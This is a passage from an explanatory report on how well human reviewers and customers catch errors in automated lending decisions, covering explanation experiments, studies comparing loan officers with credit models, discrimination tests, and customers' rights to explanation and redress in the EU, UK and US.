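Showing reviewers how the system reached its output did not improve the bankers' choices in the European experiment, where every recommendation came with an explanation on the screen. Such explanations seem useful because they could tell a reviewer where to look. If Ruth's underwriter could see that the model refused Ruth mainly because of three missed payments in one spring, she would know what to ask about.

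*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) reports a more direct test. An AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants could override its predictions. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, others saw explanations that highlighted words related to gender, and a control group saw no explanations.

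Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when the explanation highlighted gender. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw job-related words. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than having no explanation.

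Extra interventions of this kind can be harmful. Suppose an explanation makes the underwriter with the 60% catch rate change 10% more decisions, correct and incorrect alike. She now corrects 198 errors instead of 180, but also changes about 427 correct decisions instead of 388. The lender ends up with about 529 wrong decisions, 21 more than before. Her manager, who sees only that she challenges the model more often, may well think the explanations are working.

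Explanations can also reassure people when they should be suspicious. According to ScienceBlog, participants who saw job-related words in an explanation often assumed the system was free of gender bias and overrode it less, even when it might have been biased. This matters for lenders because credit models seldom use race or gender openly. An underwriter who saw in an explanation that Earnest's model used college default rates might have thought them relevant to a student loan, despite their alleged effect on Black and Hispanic applicants.

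Explanations that address fairness directly have slightly better results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested them on parole decisions and found a small positive effect on participants' performance, but no significant effect on automation bias. The paper suggests that people may shift their decisions towards the values built into the explanation. If so, their decisions improve because they adopt the designer's idea of fairness, and they would presumably adopt a bad one too. A lender using such explanations would need someone to check the fairness measure before underwriters saw them.

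### Hurried reviewers and fluent text

People who review language models increasingly check written arguments rather than the scores or yes-or-no decisions of older systems, and these arguments can be persuasive even when they are wrong. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) studied a similar situation with 302 members of the American public recruited online. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answers. People working alone do this task poorly, with an accuracy of about 55%.

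The AI was wrong about half of the 24 reviews each person saw. One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second also saw highlighted words that had influenced the verdict, and a third read an explanation by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote its explanation without access to the reasons behind the verdict, so it could have justified the opposite answer just as fluently.

Even so, participants who read these explanations relied on the advice somewhat more appropriately and were slightly more accurate. This may be because a written argument for a wrong verdict gives the reader something specific to disagree with.

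Haduong and Smith also tested people under pressure. Normally, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In one version of the task, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In another, participants received the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average instead of 30, and their accuracy fell. Both groups with explanations became worse at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

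The threat of losing money didn't help either. Among people who read ChatGPT's explanations, it reduced acceptance of good advice by 5% and rejection of bad advice by 8%, though neither change was statistically significant. This gives banks some reason to doubt that fining underwriters for each mistake would improve their reviews. The effect of haste is more worrying, because an underwriter who signs 400 loans a day has only 72 seconds for each.

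The experiment provides little evidence about vigilance because its AI was wrong half the time, which keeps people on their guard. No bank would launch a system that unreliable, and someone reviewing a language model that is nearly always right would also have to stay alert through boredom.

Evidence from banks is still mostly testimony. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told American Banker that AI output has become so good that he can see "where verification doesn't happen like it should". Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in the same article, said experience may not protect people because experts judge work quickly by recognising patterns. An output can pass without closer study if it has a suitable structure, a plausible conclusion and a professional tone, all of which language models are very good at producing.

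Suppose the bank's language model drafts a letter to Ruth about her fixed-term account and leaves out the penalty for early withdrawal. Every sentence may be true, so an employee checking the letter for mistakes will notice the omission only if she remembers the penalty or compares the letter with the product terms. She would probably notice if the letter gave the penalty as nine hundred days' interest. Reviewers may therefore be best at catching errors that look strange, which are not always the most harmful.

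Careful checking can also take more time than the system saves. Hall gives the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who spends 11 hours verifying them. The figures are hypothetical, but a bank that has bought such a system might discourage thorough review if it takes that long. Its staff would then face the same time pressure as the participants who judged hotel reviews, with much more text to read.

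### Catch rates that firms don't publish

None of this research measures how many harmful errors the reviewers at a customer's own bank catch. The Swiss participants were mostly students, and the people who judged hotel reviews were members of the public. The European study and the experiment at the German savings bank used finance professionals, but gave them only a few facts about each borrower. At the savings bank, the catch rate of one in three came from just three errors. Lay participants may care less and know less than an underwriter, but they seldom have a queue to clear or a sales target to meet, so it isn't clear that real reviewers perform better.

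Firms can easily count how often staff override a system, but this number is a poor substitute for a catch rate. The underwriter at the beginning of this section changed 568 of 10,000 decisions, an override rate of 5.7%. The lender would have ended up with 268 wrong decisions if those changes had included all 300 of the model's errors, and 868 if they had included none. A regulator who saw only the override rate, which is the same in both cases, could not tell whether review was helping.

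To calculate a catch rate, a firm must know which outputs were wrong. This is fairly simple with a chatbot, because someone can compare a sample of its answers with the product terms. It is harder with refused loans, because the lender never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias will be hard to prove in law for a similar reason, since the correct outcome of many decisions is difficult or impossible to identify. But when staff approve an applicant whom the model would have refused, the lender eventually learns whether the staff or the model was right, and researchers have used some lenders' records to make that comparison.

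## When a lender's staff improve on the model

An underwriter can improve on a credit model if she has information about the borrower that the model lacks, or if conditions have changed since developers trained it. She may have soft information, such as a borrower's explanation that he missed his card payments because he was in hospital. She can also respond sooner to changes that cause model drift. If airlines start laying off pilots, she can treat a pilot's application with more caution the same day, while the model still relies on the records of past borrowers.

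Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, estimated that automated credit scoring raised a large American car lender's profits by roughly $1,000 per loan, by letting it screen out high-risk borrowers and lend more generously to safer ones. Researchers have since studied what staff can add to such a model, and whether a lender does better without them.

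### Car loans where the machine did better

In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders began randomly assigning each application to either an automated system or its underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

Those are relative differences. In a 2021 presentation of the work, Jansen and colleagues reported that the underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent, and the system's loans made 2.7 percentage points more. The system's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. The sample contained about 140,000 loans, out of some two million applications from 4,000 dealerships. The borrowers were risky and paid an average interest rate of 18.9%. They defaulted about 23% of the time.

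The underwriters probably had little soft information, since the applications came through car dealers. They used much the same risk factors as the system, but less precisely. They followed guidelines to sort borrowers into tiers, each with its own interest rate, whereas the system put the factors into an equation. The underwriters did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones, meaning those where forecasts of default tend to be least accurate.

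Incentives also hurt the underwriters' results. Lenders bid against each other for a dealer's loans, and this lender imposed restrictions and higher rates on risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win bids had a reason to look for risky borrowers just below that threshold. The underwriters' loans just below 125% went to riskier borrowers, at lower interest rates. After three years, the system's loans in that range had a default rate about 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'.

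This was a contest between people and software, so it does not show what happens when people review the software's decisions.

### What officers learn in half an hour

From 2021 to mid-2023, a Chinese company that lends to small business owners had a model decide every application alone. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and the model rejected so many of them that it held back the company's growth. The company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer reads the model's recommendation, talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and then sets the amount, interest rate and term.

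*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 18,500 of the loans these officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them.

| Average terms | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (Chinese yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The officers made less money than the model would have, by an estimated 0.5% of the amount lent. They did better on 52% of the loans, but they fell much further behind the model on their worst loans than they got ahead of it on their best. Larger loans at lower rates would produce this pattern. On the average terms, a borrower who drew the full amount for a year would owe about 23,500 yuan in interest under the officers' decision and 23,000 under the model's. But if the borrower defaulted, the officers would have lent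 35,000 yuan more than the model.

Chen and colleagues then examined when officers did better or worse. The officers' written comments were a rare record of soft information. One officer noted that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest, and another that a client with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. The table gives the difference in the officers' contribution to profit, in percentage points of the amount lent.

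| Feature of the loan | Difference |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.9 |
| Officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.5 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.7 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 |

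The officers also did slightly worse at busy times and just before dinner. These findings are correlations, and an officer may write more about a borrower she already has good reason to trust. But soft information was associated with larger gains when officers overrode a recommended refusal, which is where it should matter most.

The estimate of the model's profit is less certain. Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have accepted the model's terms and repaid in the same proportion, even at a higher interest rate. For the 61% that the model would have refused, they compared the officer's loan with a loan on the model's suggested terms, even though the model advised against lending. Using a different interest rate for these loans did not change their conclusions about when officers help. The small average loss is still only weak evidence that the company would have earned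 more without the officers.

A lender could also capture some of this information without an officer. Once someone has noted that a borrower's son will help repay, the company can add a field for family support and train the model on it. The officers' advantage would then be limited to things they notice that nobody has thought to ask about.

### Letting lenders adjust the limit

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested discretion more directly with a randomised experiment. The lenders were 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. An information service called Credit2B used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit, and many lenders' internal rules restricted how far staff could depart from that recommendation. On 30 November 2018, about half the lenders received an on-screen slider that let staff raise or lower the limit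 if they had private information about a customer.

Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendations but did not lend more overall. They moved credit between customers, often towards firms the model scored as riskier. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the other lenders, and their customers' credit scores from an outside agency improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

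The gains came only from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Late payment grew worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. The lenders may have knowingly accepted that risk, since their total orders also rose much more than the other lenders' did.

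Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that staff can improve on a model's recommendations, but it has limits. Two months is a short time, a late invoice is a much milder failure than a default, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that sold the scores. The researchers also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although established theories of lending guided their choice. A supplier who takes weekly orders from a customer also knows far more about that customer than a bank usually knows about a car loan applicant.

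### When a shock makes the data out of date

The pandemic provided a test of model drift. Many American car lenders use software to approve or refuse clear cases and refer the rest to an analyst, who decides independently. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares the software's decisions with the analysts' before and after COVID-19 arrived.

Analysts get the harder cases, so simply comparing their decisions with the software's would mislead. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the share of automated decisions jumped. At Nissan's finance company, the share rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it rose by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 at 700. Borrowers just above and just below such a threshold are nearly alike, but software is more likely to decide the applications of those just above it. Khoei used about 180,000 loans to borrowers whose credit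 scores were within 20 points of a threshold.

Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. After it began, automated loans were an estimated 3.6 points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. These estimates are surprisingly large, since only 2.7% of all the loans in this sample defaulted within three years. They are large partly because the method divides the gap in defaults at a threshold by the change in the chance of an automated decision. After the pandemic began, crossing a threshold raised that chance by only about 5.5 points, so a gap of 0.8 points in defaults would produce an estimate of over 14 points (0.8/0.055). Any error in measuring the gap is also multiplied by about eighteen, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

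Khoei also compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that used both methods. Three-year default rates rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders, mainly among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. This comparison covers many more lenders and borrowers, but the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected defaults during the pandemic.

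After the shock, human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans, relative to the software. Khoei attributes this to underwriters anticipating layoffs and realising that government support had temporarily inflated people's credit scores. The loan data show the terms they set but not their reasons, and some may simply have followed new instructions from managers. A manager can also tighten an automated system's cut-off without waiting for new training data. Part of the human advantage in a crisis may therefore require someone in charge of the system rather than someone who reviews each loan.

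The advantage was temporary, since the gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders had updated their models. Lenders that used both methods reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points, and Khoei suggests that they had too few trained underwriters to do more.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave staff different information and different amounts of freedom.

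| Study | What staff knew that the model did not | How far staff could depart | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Probably little | Decided without the model, under pricing guidelines | Profit and default | Model did better, especially on complex loans |
| Chen and colleagues | What they learned from a short interview | Could change any term or reverse a refusal | Profit, partly estimated | About even, better with soft information |
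| Costello and colleagues | What they knew from trading with the customer | Could move a credit limit within a range | Late payment and credit scores | Staff helped with firms the model knew little about |
| Khoei | Current events | Decided referred cases under the lender's guidelines | Default | Similar at first, then staff did better after the shock |

These results suggest that whether a lender should send a difficult case to a person, as people often advise, depends on why the case is difficult. If Ruth has five debts, an irregular income and an old bankruptcy, the hard part is weighing many known facts, which software tends to do better. Chen's officers did worst with borrowers who had loans elsewhere, and Jansen's underwriters did worst on complex loans. A person may help if Ruth has just moved to the country and has no credit record, provided they can find the facts the lender lacks.

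Staff also have to override the model selectively, because when it is usually right, even a low rate of needless changes can outweigh many corrections. Tian Lu of Arizona State University saw this in his field experiment with loan evaluators, *The Power of Disagreement*. He said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from a small number of overrides and that frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind the model's recommendation did not disagree much more often than the others, but they chose better when to disagree, especially when the factors seemed to contradict each other.

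That is more encouraging than the experiment with short biographies, in which explanations failed to make people's overrides more accurate. Loan evaluators may simply be better than members of the public at spotting a contradiction in a credit file. Lu gives no figures for the gains in the interview.

### The applicants who never got a loan

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Studies of lending therefore lack repayment data on people who didn't get loans, which is known as the selection problem.

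| | Staff approve | Staff refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Model would approve** | Lender sees whether the borrower repays | Nobody finds out |
| **Model would refuse** | Lender sees whether the borrower repays | Nobody finds out |

If staff approve 100 applicants whom the model would have refused, and 85 repay, the lender knows that its staff prevented 85 wrongful refusals and added 15 bad loans. If staff refuse 100 applicants whom the model would have approved, the lender's records don't show whether 90 of them would have repaid or only 40. Chen's sample contains only approved loans, so it could make officers look good at overriding refusals while leaving out every good customer they turned away.

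The same problem affects results on default rates. Khoei's underwriters had fewer defaults after the pandemic began, but refusing thousands of people who would have repaid could have produced the same default rate. Random assignment does not fully solve the problem. Jansen and colleagues know that the two groups of applications were alike, but they cannot observe whether the people whom the underwriters or the system refused would have repaid.

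Researchers can compare strict and lenient loan officers to estimate how often some refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 similar applicants. The strict officer approves 500, of whom 25 default, and the lenient one approves 600, of whom 37 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 loans go to people whom only the strict officer would refuse, and 88 of them repay. Researchers can't use this comparison to estimate repayment among applicants whom both officers would refuse.

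A change in the rules can provide similar evidence, though in the following case the improvement came from relying more on the algorithm. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders used one of two automated systems to underwrite around two thirds of new American mortgages in 2023. In *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, Rahman (2024) studied what happened when a major system of this kind dropped restrictions on the automated assessment of certain applicants. Developers had introduced the restrictions because poor data made the risk estimates inaccurate. After the change, more people obtained mortgages and credit risk did not noticeably increase, which suggests that the restrictions had kept out many people who would have repaid.

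A lender could measure wrongful refusals directly by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. It would lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers would take on debts they could not repay. The lender would therefore have to keep the loans small and exclude anyone who clearly could not afford them.

### Profit and the borrower's interests

Even complete repayment records would not show whether borrowers were better off. Jansen and Chen mainly measured the lender's profit, and a higher interest rate raises profit at the borrower's expense.

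The automated system in Jansen's study charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher than the underwriters did on average, or 0.29 points higher after adjusting for differences in the borrowers, cars and loans. On a five-year loan of $15,000 at about 18.9%, the larger difference costs a borrower about $220, or 1.5% of the loan. The system's extra profit was 2.7%, so higher prices could account for about half the gain on loans that run to the end, though many borrowers default or repay early. The system's lower default rate may also partly reflect which applicants got loans, so it does not mean that the same borrower was less likely to default with the system.

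Officers score worse on Chen's profit measure when they charge less. A borrower who pays 14.5% instead of 18.2%, or who would otherwise have been refused a loan, may be much better off, while the lender records a small loss. But the officers also lent more, and for longer, and the extra 35,000 yuan adds to the debt of a shopkeeper whose business fails.

Khoei's measure is closer to borrowers' interests, because borrowers who default can lose their car and damage their credit record. But it leaves out people who could not get to work because a cautious underwriter offered them too small a loan, and it does not show whether borrowers who repaid had to go without food or fall behind on the rent. Khoei also found that borrowers shared the cost of the models' failures, since fully automated lenders raised interest rates by about 0.4 points relative to other lenders.

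A study of borrower welfare would have to follow approved and refused applicants for several years and record their other debts, employment and missed bills. Until researchers do this, a lender that cites these results to show that its staff or software makes better decisions should say who those decisions are better for.

### Favouritism and unequal treatment

An officer who is free to consider Ruth's stay in hospital is also free to favour people like himself. In Chen's data, 5% of loans went to borrowers from the same place of origin as the officer, and the officers' contribution to profit was about a point lower on these loans. This is consistent with favouritism, but Chen and colleagues could not see whether the officers had refused similar applicants from elsewhere.

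In July 2024 the company began to judge officers equally on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. After that, the loss on hometown loans was no longer statistically significant. Officers may become more careful about favours when bad loans affect their own pay. The new rule would do less to stop an officer from refusing good applicants from another region, because a refused loan never appears as a default.

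Wang (2014) compared loan officers who used credit scores with a lender that relied on such data alone. The officers could see each borrower's whole file, including notes, references and photographs. A photograph might tell an officer something useful, but it also shows the applicant's race and approximate age. In *Can Loan Officers Outperform Computers*, an opinion piece for American Banker, Wang concludes that officers are valuable to lenders "despite their biases". This conclusion covers only the benefit to lenders, which applicants who lose out because of those biases do not share.

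Other research suggests that automation can reduce discrimination. Khoei cites Howell and colleagues (2024), and Jansen and colleagues cite earlier studies. But a model can learn unequal treatment from past decisions. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged this of Earnest, whose underwriters had decided inconsistently. A lender therefore has to check its staff and its model separately.

Comparing average default rates between groups is a poor way to test whether staff favoured one of them. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with more than a 9% chance of default. If most approved applicants in one group have about a 2% chance, and most in another have about a 7% chance, the second group will default more often. This doesn't show that staff favoured the second group, because both groups faced the same standard.

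A better test for discrimination compares borrowers from each group who only just got a loan. If staff lend to one group up to a 9% risk of default but stop at 5% for another, the last borrowers accepted from the second group will be safer and, on the same loan terms, more profitable, which means the lender is turning away good customers from that group. Random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient officers can help researchers find these borderline borrowers, but the test still cannot detect discrimination against people every officer refuses.

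## Whether customers can spot and correct errors themselves

When a lender wrongly refuses a good borrower, its records never show the mistake, but the borrower may recognise it. She knows things about herself that were not available to the model or the underwriter, and she has more reason than the underwriter to look for an error. To get it corrected, she has to learn that software was involved, understand what it did and recognise that something is wrong. Then she has to complain, reach someone with the authority to change the outcome, and obtain redress.

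Some customers drop out at each step, so most can end up without redress even if no single step looks especially hard. Suppose 1,000 customers suffer an error, and 70% of those remaining get through each of the six steps. Then 240 complain and only 118 obtain redress. These figures are invented, and customers can sometimes skip a step. Ruth, for example, can complain about a frozen account without knowing what froze it.

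### Noticing the decision

Customers notice some errors immediately, such as when a bank blocks a legitimate payment. A customer who is refused a loan knows about the refusal, but not whether the lender made a mistake. She may notice nothing at all if a wrong entry in her credit file raises her interest rate, or if a robo-adviser puts too much of her money into shares. A borrower who gets a loan she can't afford is unlikely to complain when she receives it.

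In autumn 2025, Consumer Reports surveyed 4,073 American adults and found that many believed companies charge personalised prices, but few had knowingly encountered one. Either such prices are rarer than people think or customers can't detect them.

Some rights apply only when software made the decision, so it matters whether customers know that it did. Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and a customer who assumes that a person refused her may never ask for the review she is owed. In the same survey, 92% wanted to know when AI is involved in a financial decision, and 77% wanted the right to opt out of AI decisions on major matters. Only 8% thought that current law protects them adequately. A notice that a bank uses AI would meet the first demand, but it would not help customers find errors.

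### Five credit card decisions

The best evidence on whether explanations help customers find errors comes from *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an FCA research note on an online experiment with 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined applying for a credit card in five situations. In each one, they saw a profile of the applicant, which they had to treat as true, and a letter with the lender's decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and they earned money for each correct judgment.

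The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- A data list gave six facts available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them, with the source of each and the average for past applicants.
- A list of factors gave only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- A combined explanation gave the facts used, with all of these details.
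- The last kind added the exact rule, for example that the lender rejects anyone with a debt collection account opened in the past two years.

Two of the five decisions were correct. In the other three, the lender refused someone it should have accepted. One of these refusals came from a wrong input, a debt collection account that the letter listed but that did not appear in the applicant's profile.

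The other two came from flawed logic in the lender's own rule, which it had followed using correct data. One applicant earned £180,000 and was using 11% of her credit limit, but the algorithm used only her single collection account. Another earned £280,000, but the algorithm ignored her income and rejected her for a late payment and heavy use of a small credit limit.

The table shows the share of people with the data list who judged each decision correctly, and how far the other groups differed from them in percentage points.

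| Decision | Data list | Factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal from a wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one fact alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The data list made the wrong input slightly harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, and the second effect was much larger. Belton and colleagues suggest the wrong input was harder to spot because people with the data list had six rows to check, while those who saw only the factors had just the one containing the mistake.

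For the flawed logic, they suggest that explaining how an algorithm works leads people to check whether the lender followed its logic, instead of asking whether the logic makes sense. An applicant who reads that the lender rejects anyone with a collection account, and sees that she has one, may conclude that the refusal is correct. Another possible reason is that the data list put the applicant's £180,000 income next to an average of £43,166, while the other letters in that case left her income out. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

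The effect of the rule is clearer because the last two groups saw otherwise identical letters. Adding the rule reduced the share who challenged the refusal based on one fact from 71% to 59%, and the share who challenged the refusal that ignored income from 36% to 31%. It did not help with any of the five decisions.

Participants with the data list were better at challenging mistakes but felt less confident about doing so. Of this group, 72% felt confident about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, and 62% thought they had enough information. In the other groups, these shares were 4 to 6 and 12 to 16 percentage points higher, respectively. A lender that tested its letters by asking customers which they preferred could therefore choose one that made them worse at challenging its mistakes.

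Real customers would probably find fewer errors than the participants did. Three of the five decisions were wrong, the researchers had warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes, and the true facts were on the screen. A real applicant has to remember whether she ever had a collection account, often while she is upset about being refused.

The judgments about flawed logic also depended on a simplified model the researchers built to predict missed payments. A participant who accepted the refusal of a high earner using 80% of her credit limit was not necessarily careless, since real lenders consider more than that model did. So the 51% is hard to interpret by itself. The differences between the groups are more reliable because everyone judged the same five cases.

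### Saying what is wrong

The letters also warned applicants that the lender would reconsider only if they gave a "valid, appropriate reason". Participants who challenged a decision therefore had to choose a reason from a list. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows that many who were right to challenge a decision chose the wrong reason.

Among people who challenged the wrong input, 69% of those shown the data list correctly said that the lender had entered their information incorrectly, compared with 80% of those shown the list of factors. About 64% of people shown the data list both challenged the decision and named the error, compared with about 76% of those shown the factors. The data list's small disadvantage with wrong inputs therefore grows to about 12 points if the lender requires a correct reason.

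For the refusal that ignored income, the same calculation gives about 31% with the data list and 14% with the combined explanation and rule. Participants did worst when the refusal was based on one fact alone, with 19% of challengers who had the data list choosing the right reason. But most of the others said the algorithm had ignored a relevant fact, which was also true, and a sensible lender would look into either complaint.

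Many participants also misunderstood what the algorithm did. The letters explained that it only helped the lender's staff find risky applications and made no decisions itself. When asked to choose among several descriptions of its role, 46% of people with the data list correctly answered that it compares applicants with similar profiles and flags high-risk ones for manual review. Adding the rule to the combined explanation lowered the share of correct answers by 11 points, perhaps because a rule that ends in "reject the application" sounds automatic. Some of the wrong answers also mentioned manual review, so the result does not mean that most people missed the human role. But an applicant who thinks the software decided alone may not realise she could ask an officer to look again.

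### What a refused customer is entitled to know

Customers in the European Union have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but one Austrian customer had to go back to court to get hers. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of its decision. When she tried to enforce that judgment, another court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to tell her.

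*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out what a firm must tell a customer whose credit it assesses automatically. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. If the firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

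The FCA's experiment gives some support to the CJEU's doubts about algorithms, though for a different reason. The CJEU worried that customers wouldn't understand them. The experiment's rule was a sentence or two long and fairly easy to follow, but it still made people worse at challenging bad decisions.

Belton and colleagues did not test the CJEU's suggestion to explain what would have changed the result. Suppose the lender tells Ruth that it would have accepted her without the collection account. If she never had one, she will see the mistake immediately. If she did, she may find the rule unreasonable or take the explanation as confirmation that the refusal was fair.

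American law gives refused borrowers less explanation. If the lender's letter leaves out its reasons, the applicant has 60 days to request them. Either way, the reasons can be brief. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes official commentary that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an application". For example, the lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

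If the bank has recorded that Ruth has lived at her address for six months instead of six years, a letter that lists only "length of residence" will not show her the error. All the letters in the FCA's experiment gave the applicant's own figures, so the American minimum is less informative than any of them. Ruth can ask for a free copy of her credit report if the refusal was based on one, but it will not show what she entered on the form or how the bank interpreted it.

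In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew guidance that included its advice on how the duty to give reasons applies to AI, but the duty still stands. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) said that a lender with a complex model could not rely on a checklist of sample reasons that did not accurately describe why it had refused someone. Earnest's drop-down menu of reasons had a similar fault.

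The withdrawal also covered an earlier circular on complex algorithms. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms. In April 2026, the agency narrowed Regulation B, the rule that contains the duty. The law firm Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* lists three main changes, including an end to liability for disparate impact, and none concerns the notice of reasons. The CFPB's commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but Cohen points out in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that a lender must name any single factor that triggers an automatic refusal.

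Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks there must disclose when AI is used in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct inaccuracies. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, where a mistake can harm a borrower more than a refusal would.

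Judging by the FCA's experiment, Colorado's approach should work well for wrong inputs. It may work less well for flawed logic, because a customer who sees only the data the AI used may not notice that it ignored her income.

How a customer corrects a wrong input depends on where the lender got it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If it came from a credit bureau, she can dispute it there under federal law. She is unlikely to know the source unless somebody tells her. The data list in the FCA's experiment gave the source of every item.

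### Reaching someone who can change the decision

A British customer must normally complain to the firm first. The firm generally has eight weeks to answer, after which she can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. She has no such route for advice from a general-purpose chatbot. An American can complain to the company directly or through the CFPB's website, which forwards the complaint to the company for a response. Either way, the complaint goes back to the firm that made the mistake, and the customer may have to get past its software before she reaches anyone who can help.

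In its 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, the CFPB estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described customers who got stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. It also warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction.

The report is now mainly of historical interest. It described risks but did not give customers a right to a human agent. The chatbots it covered were mostly simpler than today's, which understand complaints better but can also give wrong answers more persuasively. The laws on disputed transactions still apply, but the CFPB said in its May 2025 notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and that other federal agencies and the states can also act.

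Customers can spot and report an error and still not get it corrected. In October 2024, the CFPB penalised Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs over the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman issued and customers managed in Apple's app. Customers reported disputed charges through the app, and Apple was supposed to pass them to Goldman to investigate. The CFPB found that Apple had failed to forward tens of thousands of disputes, and that Goldman had mishandled many of those it did receive.

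Part of the problem was an extra form that Apple introduced in 2020. If a customer had reported a charge but did not fill in the form, the dispute went no further. Some customers waited a long time for refunds, and some ended up with wrong information on their credit reports.

Goldman had to pay at least $19.8 million to customers plus a $45 million penalty, and Apple paid a $25 million penalty. The order also covered misleading statements about interest-free payment plans, so the $19.8 million does not measure the harm from lost disputes. The CFPB did not blame an AI model. The complaints were lost in a process that involved a form and two companies, and the same thing could happen just as easily if a chatbot took the complaint and another firm had to resolve it.

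Some firms have cut human customer service too far and then partly restored it. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, reversed the cuts, and admitted that it had not adequately considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

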